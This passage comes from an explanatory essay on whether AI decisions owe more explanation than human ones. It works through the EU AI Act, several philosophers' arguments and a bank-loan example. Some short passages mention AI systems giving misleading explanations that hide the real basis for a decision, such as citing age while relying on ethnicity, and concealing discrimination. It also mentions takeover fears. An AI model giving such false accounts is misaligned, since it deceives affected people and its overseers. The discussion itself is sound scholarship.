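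Here too, the duty depends on the decision's effect and on the use of a listed kind of system, regardless of how that system reasons. The explanation has to cover the main elements of the decision as well as the system's role, and those elements may include what a human official added to the system's output. If a loan officer refused the baker after reading a program's recommendation, the bank would have to explain what the program contributed and the bank's reasons for refusing her.

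It is less clear when people can use this right. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed the main rules on high-risk systems but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so as the law is worded, Article 86 already applies. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk. For the systems that Article 86 covers, these rules apply only from 2 December 2027. A company might argue that, until then, no system legally counts as high-risk, so nobody can demand an explanation under Article 86.

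Under the European Union's amended rules, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that kept its old program unchanged might therefore never owe the baker an explanation under Article 86, although it could still owe her one under the GDPR.

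The woman whose mammogram an AI tool reads would probably have no right under Article 86, even if the tool were new, because the article covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and access to essential services. Diagnostic software generally comes under the Act as a medical device, through Annex I.

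## Whether similarity to human reasoning removes the need to explain

Legal requirements to explain a decision depend mostly on how it affects people, not on how the decision-maker reasons. Whether the reasoning should matter morally is a separate question. Suppose a loan officer may refuse a baker a loan with a sentence or two about her debts. Critics who demand a much fuller explanation when a program refuses her are applying a double standard, because they expect more transparency from machines than from people who make the same decisions. Philosophers disagree about whether this double standard is justified.

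### The argument against a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, give the best-known argument for holding people and machines to the same standard. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human decisions are opaque. People often don't know what led them to a decision, and the reasons they give afterwards may be wrong.
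2. People still accept a human decision if the decider gives practical reasons for it, meaning the beliefs and aims that support it. Nobody asks what happened in her brain.
3. How much transparency a decision requires depends on what is at stake, not on who or what makes it.
4. Programs can give explanations of the same kind.
5. So programs owe explanations of that kind, and people shouldn't expect an account of their inner workings as well.

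Human decisions can be opaque too. In lending, one researcher says, much depends on the first few seconds and on whether the decider likes the applicant, so a well-groomed young person has a better chance of a loan than a dishevelled one. A judge may decide which outcome is fair and then search for a precedent to support it, and one review of the research found that prejudicial media coverage affects both judges and jurors.

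Zerilli and colleagues take their standard of explanation from Dennett's intentional stance. If Mary stays home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons explain her choice well, and a description of billions of neurons would be no use to a friend who asked. Dennett used the stance to predict behaviour, whereas Zerilli and colleagues use it to decide what a decision-maker owes to other people. They want a program's explanations to be about as detailed as Mary's, picking out the few factors that mattered most, but they don't need the program to have beliefs like hers.

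They think programs can already provide this. A car insurer could tell a driver that her age lowered her predicted risk of an accident and her night trips raised it. Or it could tell her that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done at most 10% of her driving at night. The bank's account of the baker's missed payments would also count.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanation but object to stricter demands. In 2018, a British House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to use a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Such a rule might keep the most accurate programs out of hospitals and courts, where people can't fully explain their decisions either.

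The third premise faces several objections. One is that a single program may decide millions of cases. A supreme court in effect does the same, and Zerilli and colleagues reply that a wider impact only means higher stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. Another is that nobody can punish a program, but they think punishment exists to restrain human motives that programs lack. A third is that committee members have to justify themselves to one another, but a bad justification can still persuade people. In a well-known experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if she added "because I have to make copies", which is no reason to let her go first. Zerilli and colleagues allow one exception, which is that regulators might reasonably hold machines to a higher standard if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people.

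The argument works well against rules that ban a program for a fault its human replacement shares. The second premise is weaker. Experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people accept human decisions partly because they overestimate how well they understand them. If so, their acceptance doesn't show that practical reasons are good enough, and consistency might equally mean requiring fuller explanations from loan officers.

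The phrase "of the same kind" also covers both justifications and explanations. A loan officer's reasons often justify a decision without showing what caused it, while a list of the factors that changed a program's score is meant to explain the score. An accurate list therefore explains more than such reasons do, but if the list is inaccurate, comparing the program with people only excuses the error.

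### When the inner workings matter

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, describe two situations in which they think machines should meet a higher standard. One is a malfunction, as in the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. The plane, a Boeing 737 Max, had software that adjusted its angle and relied heavily on a single sensor. The sensor sent a false reading, and the software pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was going up and "decided" to correct this. That account leaves out the sensor, which an engineer needs to know about to prevent another crash.

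People's behaviour is sometimes better explained by how their brains work than by their intentions, as when a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities. But nobody understands the brain well enough to give such explanations routinely, whereas engineers can often examine a program's design. Engineers can also change the design, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold them more responsible for what a program does than for what another person does. They conclude that programs should be more transparent than people by default, although the drawbacks of transparency may sometimes be too great.

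The crash shows that somebody needs to understand the design, but not that everyone affected does. Suppose a programming error made the bank count each missed payment twice. The engineers would have to find the faulty line of code, while the baker would only need to know that the bank had miscounted and would reconsider. Zerilli and colleagues could accept this, since they already want independent reviews of high-stakes decisions, but they would have to give up their general preference for explanations that leave out the design.

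The other situation arises when nobody can put a network's reasons into words. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that decides whether a picture contains a dog, partly by calculating a quantity such as:

x<sub>1</sub><sup>7</sup> × (1 / x<sub>2</sub><sup>3</sup>) × x<sub>4</sub> × ∛x<sub>5</sub>

Each x stands for the colour of one pixel. The quantity may help to identify dogs, but it doesn't correspond to a belief such as "dogs have four legs". Turning pixel x<sub>2</sub> blue might change the network's answer on one picture but not on the next, so knowing about that pixel wouldn't help predict its answers. Dennett's stance requires successful prediction, so it doesn't apply here. A second program could offer an approximate reason in ordinary words, but nobody could check whether it matched what the network did. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that only an explanation of the network's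 design remains.

This problem is more serious for images than for loans, because people can't interpret a single pixel. They do understand "missed payments", so the bank can still give the baker a counterfactual explanation.

It is also unclear how a design explanation would help a patient. A list of weights wouldn't give her the reason she was missing. The argument may better support testing such networks thoroughly, or not using them in some cases, than giving design explanations to the people affected. Some human judgements, such as a radiologist's first impression of a mammogram, have the same problem.

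Similarity to human reasoning makes a difference, because a network that used human concepts could have reasons that people would understand. But it might still report those reasons inaccurately.

### Two kinds of opacity

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill doesn't dispute that opaque programs can be as transparent as people. But he denies that this makes calls for more transparent AI mistaken, because what matters to him is what is hidden in each.

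Hill describes people's hidden processes as stable, uniform and safe. They evolved slowly, in similar environments, and vary little from person to person. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. Some writers fear that an AI might carry out a harmless instruction in a way that destroys humanity, for example by turning the universe into paper clips. Hill says that no human decision-maker would choose that, however opaque her thinking. He also has the more ordinary worry that programs will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. He wouldn't trust people with decisions either if their hidden processes were as varied and as indifferent to human concerns as those of AI might be, so he doesn't regard the stricter demand for explanations from AI as a double standard.

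This is close to the argument from similarity, since people get more lenient treatment because of how they think. The skin cancer classifier illustrates Hill's worry. It mistook a dermatologist's ink for a symptom, which the dermatologist herself would hardly do. A plausible remark about the mole's ragged edge would have hidden the mistake.

But calling human judgement "safe" is too generous. Loan officers have refused people because of their race, and the familiarity of that prejudice did little to help the applicants. "Uniform" needs qualifying too, since the errors of the image networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested overlapped more than people's errors did. Hill's best point may be that people have had a long time to learn how other people make mistakes.

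Greater danger doesn't always call for greater transparency. A bank could also respond by testing its program more thoroughly or limiting which decisions the program may make. A new form of discrimination might become visible only when someone compared thousands of applications, and then an explanation of the baker's refusal wouldn't reveal it.

### Reasons that change later decisions

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, objects to the claim that people and machines are equally opaque. He accepts that people often invent reasons after a decision. But he argues that giving a reason also commits a person to acting on it, and that others will criticise her if she doesn't.

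Suppose a loan officer refuses a baker because she dislikes the baker's manner, but says, and believes, that the problem is the baker's debts. The next applicant has the same debts and a charming manner. Because the loan officer gave debt as her reason, she is under some pressure to refuse him too. If she does, debt has become one of her real reasons, and applicants can predict her decisions better than before.

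Peters finds some evidence for this in later experiments on choices that researchers had secretly swapped. When participants chose again between the same two faces, those who had justified the swapped choice tended to pick the face they had given reasons for, not the one they originally preferred. In another experiment, researchers misled people about their own answers to policy questions. The resulting change in their attitudes could last at least a week, especially if they had given reasons.

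Giving a reason can change how a person makes later decisions, but machine explanations often lack this effect. Many come from a second program that builds a simpler model of the first one's decisions and has no influence on it. Peters imagines a program that relies on ethnicity to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, while the explaining program cites age. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explanation will often seem to work. A person who had cited age might start to rely on it, but the program's explanation will remain wrong until someone notices.

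Even if Peters is right, this makes a stated reason a better account of future decisions, not of the one already made. The baker might learn how to satisfy the loan officer next time, but she would still have a false explanation of why she was refused. The experiments are also indirect evidence, because they show that preferences can shift towards a stated choice, not that a stated reason starts to determine decisions in other cases. Peters argues that people must be fairly consistent because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. That may be true among colleagues, but a loan applicant never sees the other applicants' files. He claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and he knows of no study that directly compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

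The contrast is also less clear for language models than for the systems he discusses, because a model's stated reason stays in the conversation and can influence what it writes next. In the hint tests, researchers could sway a model by telling it that it had given a particular answer earlier. This is a little like being held to one's word, though the tests involved answers rather than reasons, and the influence would normally end with the conversation.

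Peters adds that expert intuitions may once have been explicit. A doctor can learn a rule, practise it until it becomes automatic and then forget where it came from. Her judgement is then opaque but still has a respectable source. Peters acknowledges that people absorb prejudices in the same way. The doctor may therefore not be able to tell which of her intuitions came from her training.

He also warns that designing machines to give human-sounding reasons could mislead people, who may assume the machine will stand by what it said. A bank could reduce this risk by committing itself to the reasons its program gives and checking later decisions against them.

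### Alternatives to explanation

Both sides so far assume that the remedy for opacity is some sort of explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that explanations of neural networks already exist. An engineer could list every calculation that led to the baker's refusal. A longer list would be harder to understand, but it would still be an explanation. They think people who call for explanations are often asking for ones they can understand.

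As Erasmus and colleagues report, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2019 that attempts to define interpretability are misguided, because they make greater transparency seem like the only solution to the problems opacity causes. There do seem to be other solutions, since the bank can test for discrimination with nearly identical applications and for accuracy by comparing predictions with what happened.

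The case for relying on a track record is clearest in medicine. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, describes an older ideal for expert systems, which are programs that reproduce a specialist's advice. Such a system should be able to justify its advice using a causal model of its field and the field's principles. For a loan, the model might include that a shortage of cash leads to default, and a principle might be that banks shouldn't lend to people who are unlikely to repay. A neural network usually supplies neither. But Erasmus and colleagues place London among those who think this is no special problem for AI, because human decision-makers raise similar issues. London's *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* adds that clinicians routinely overestimate their ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods that often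 do better. A hospital that chose between a clinician and a statistical method by how convincing their reasons were might therefore choose the one that was wrong more often.

A track record covers only the conditions in which it was collected, which was the problem with the skin cancer classifier's record. A tool's track record may also differ from that of its users, as when readers in the British breast screening study overruled correct results.

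A further difficulty with lending is that a bank can't see whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Suppose a bank lends to 900 of 1,000 applicants and 18 default. It knows that 98% of its loans were sound, but not how many of the 100 people it refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to some of them.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, suggest how a record could help to justify individual decisions. The organisation would publish what the system is for, how well it achieves this, and how that was measured. They argue that if the goals are acceptable and the organisation applies the system consistently, all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. Similarly, a fair pass mark in an examination will fail some candidates who would have done the job well. This argument is plausible if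 the baker is an unlucky exception, but much less so if the bank has confused her with someone else.

Some philosophers would replace explanation with justification. On their view, the baker wants to know why the refusal was correct, if it was. An account of what the program did may not tell her, because programs often rely on stand-ins. Her postcode might stand in for local rents, which affect her ability to repay. A second program could generate an argument for the decision from her rent and her debts, even if these had played no part in it. If it produced only a poor argument, a loan officer would have some reason to suspect that the refusal was wrong.

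That depends on the loan officer recognising a poor argument. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that most people are bad at this, although experts might do better. Justifications can also conceal unequal treatment. Suppose the program requires 60 points from most applicants but 65 from those in one district. Both thresholds are prudent, so the bank could give a sound argument for refusing an applicant from that district who has 62 points. An auditor who compared many such arguments might notice the difference, but the applicant couldn't.

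### One refused loan and four purposes

Whether similarity removes the need for an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose the bank that refused the baker had a choice of two programs. The familiar one reasons as the bank's loan officers do and shares their biases, including a distrust of her district. The alien one relies on patterns that no loan officer would recognise, but its record is excellent. When the bank tested it by lending to a sample of people the program would have refused, nine in ten of them defaulted.

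An employee who reviews refusals can guess the familiar program's decision by considering what she would decide, so she has less need of explanations to predict it. But she also needs to know when the program will be wrong, and similarity makes its mistakes harder to catch. If she too would count the district against the baker, the refusal will look right to her and she will let it stand.

With the alien program, she knows that about one refusal in ten is a mistake, but not which ones. An explanation would help if it cited something she could check, such as a figure in the baker's accounts. If it cited a pattern that meant nothing to her, a reliable estimate of how likely the refusal was to be correct would probably be more useful.

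To contest the decision, however, the baker needs to know what information it was based on. Suppose the two missed payments belong to another customer with the same name. Even if she reasons exactly as the program does, projection won't reveal the mistake, because she doesn't know what is in her file. Similarity therefore does very little to reduce her need for an explanation, whether a program or a loan officer decides.

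When a machine shares human biases, the need for explanation increases. If the baker imagines herself in the familiar program's place, she will probably think of her debts and not of the points it deducted for her postcode. She would learn of the deduction only if the bank disclosed it or someone tested for it. Zerilli and colleagues think that bias is usually easier to correct in machines than in people, because it tends to come from data that don't affect the system's internal structure. That is an odd claim about neural networks, whose weights come from their training data. Even so, a bank can retrain a program more easily than it can change how its loan officers feel about a district.

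The alien program might have refused her partly because she pays her suppliers late at night. She could dispute that she does this, but she would have trouble arguing about whether it should count. She would need to know whether the pattern predicts default and isn't a stand-in for something the bank isn't allowed to consider, such as her ethnicity. The program's record of accurate predictions can't settle this, because a program may predict well by using that kind of information.

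An explanation can also show respect, even if the baker can't use it. Someone whose friend cancels dinner may guess the reason correctly and still feel that the friend should have told her. Likewise, the bank may owe the baker its reasons even if she could have worked them out. Respect seems to require that somebody considered her case properly and will take responsibility for the result, and a program that reasons like a loan officer doesn't guarantee either.

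Explaining a decision also requires honesty. People in the photocopier queue accepted an empty reason, which shows how easy they were to placate. If the familiar program refused the baker because of her district, that was unfair, and politely blaming her debts would also be deceptive. The bank may be unable to give her a true reason for the alien program's decision that she could understand. It could still admit this, tell her how often the program is wrong and offer to have someone review her case. That may be enough for a small overdraft, but it seems inadequate if the loan will decide whether her bakery survives.

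Finally, people may want to learn something from the program. Similarity usually reduces the need for an explanation in this case, since the bank's loan officers can't learn much about credit from a program that reasons as they do. But they may learn something about themselves. A loan officer may not realise that she marks down applicants from the baker's district, but the bank can run the program on the same application with different postcodes. The more closely the program resembles the loan officers, the better the evidence this test gives about their bias.

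People could learn more from the alien program, which may have found signs of financial trouble that nobody had noticed, just as grandmasters got new ideas from AlphaZero's games. The bank would have to test each pattern on new borrowers, in case it was an accident of the old records, like the surgical ink. Such discoveries are less useful to the baker, who mainly wants to know what to change before she applies again. For that she needs an accurate account of what counted against her, whichever program the bank used.
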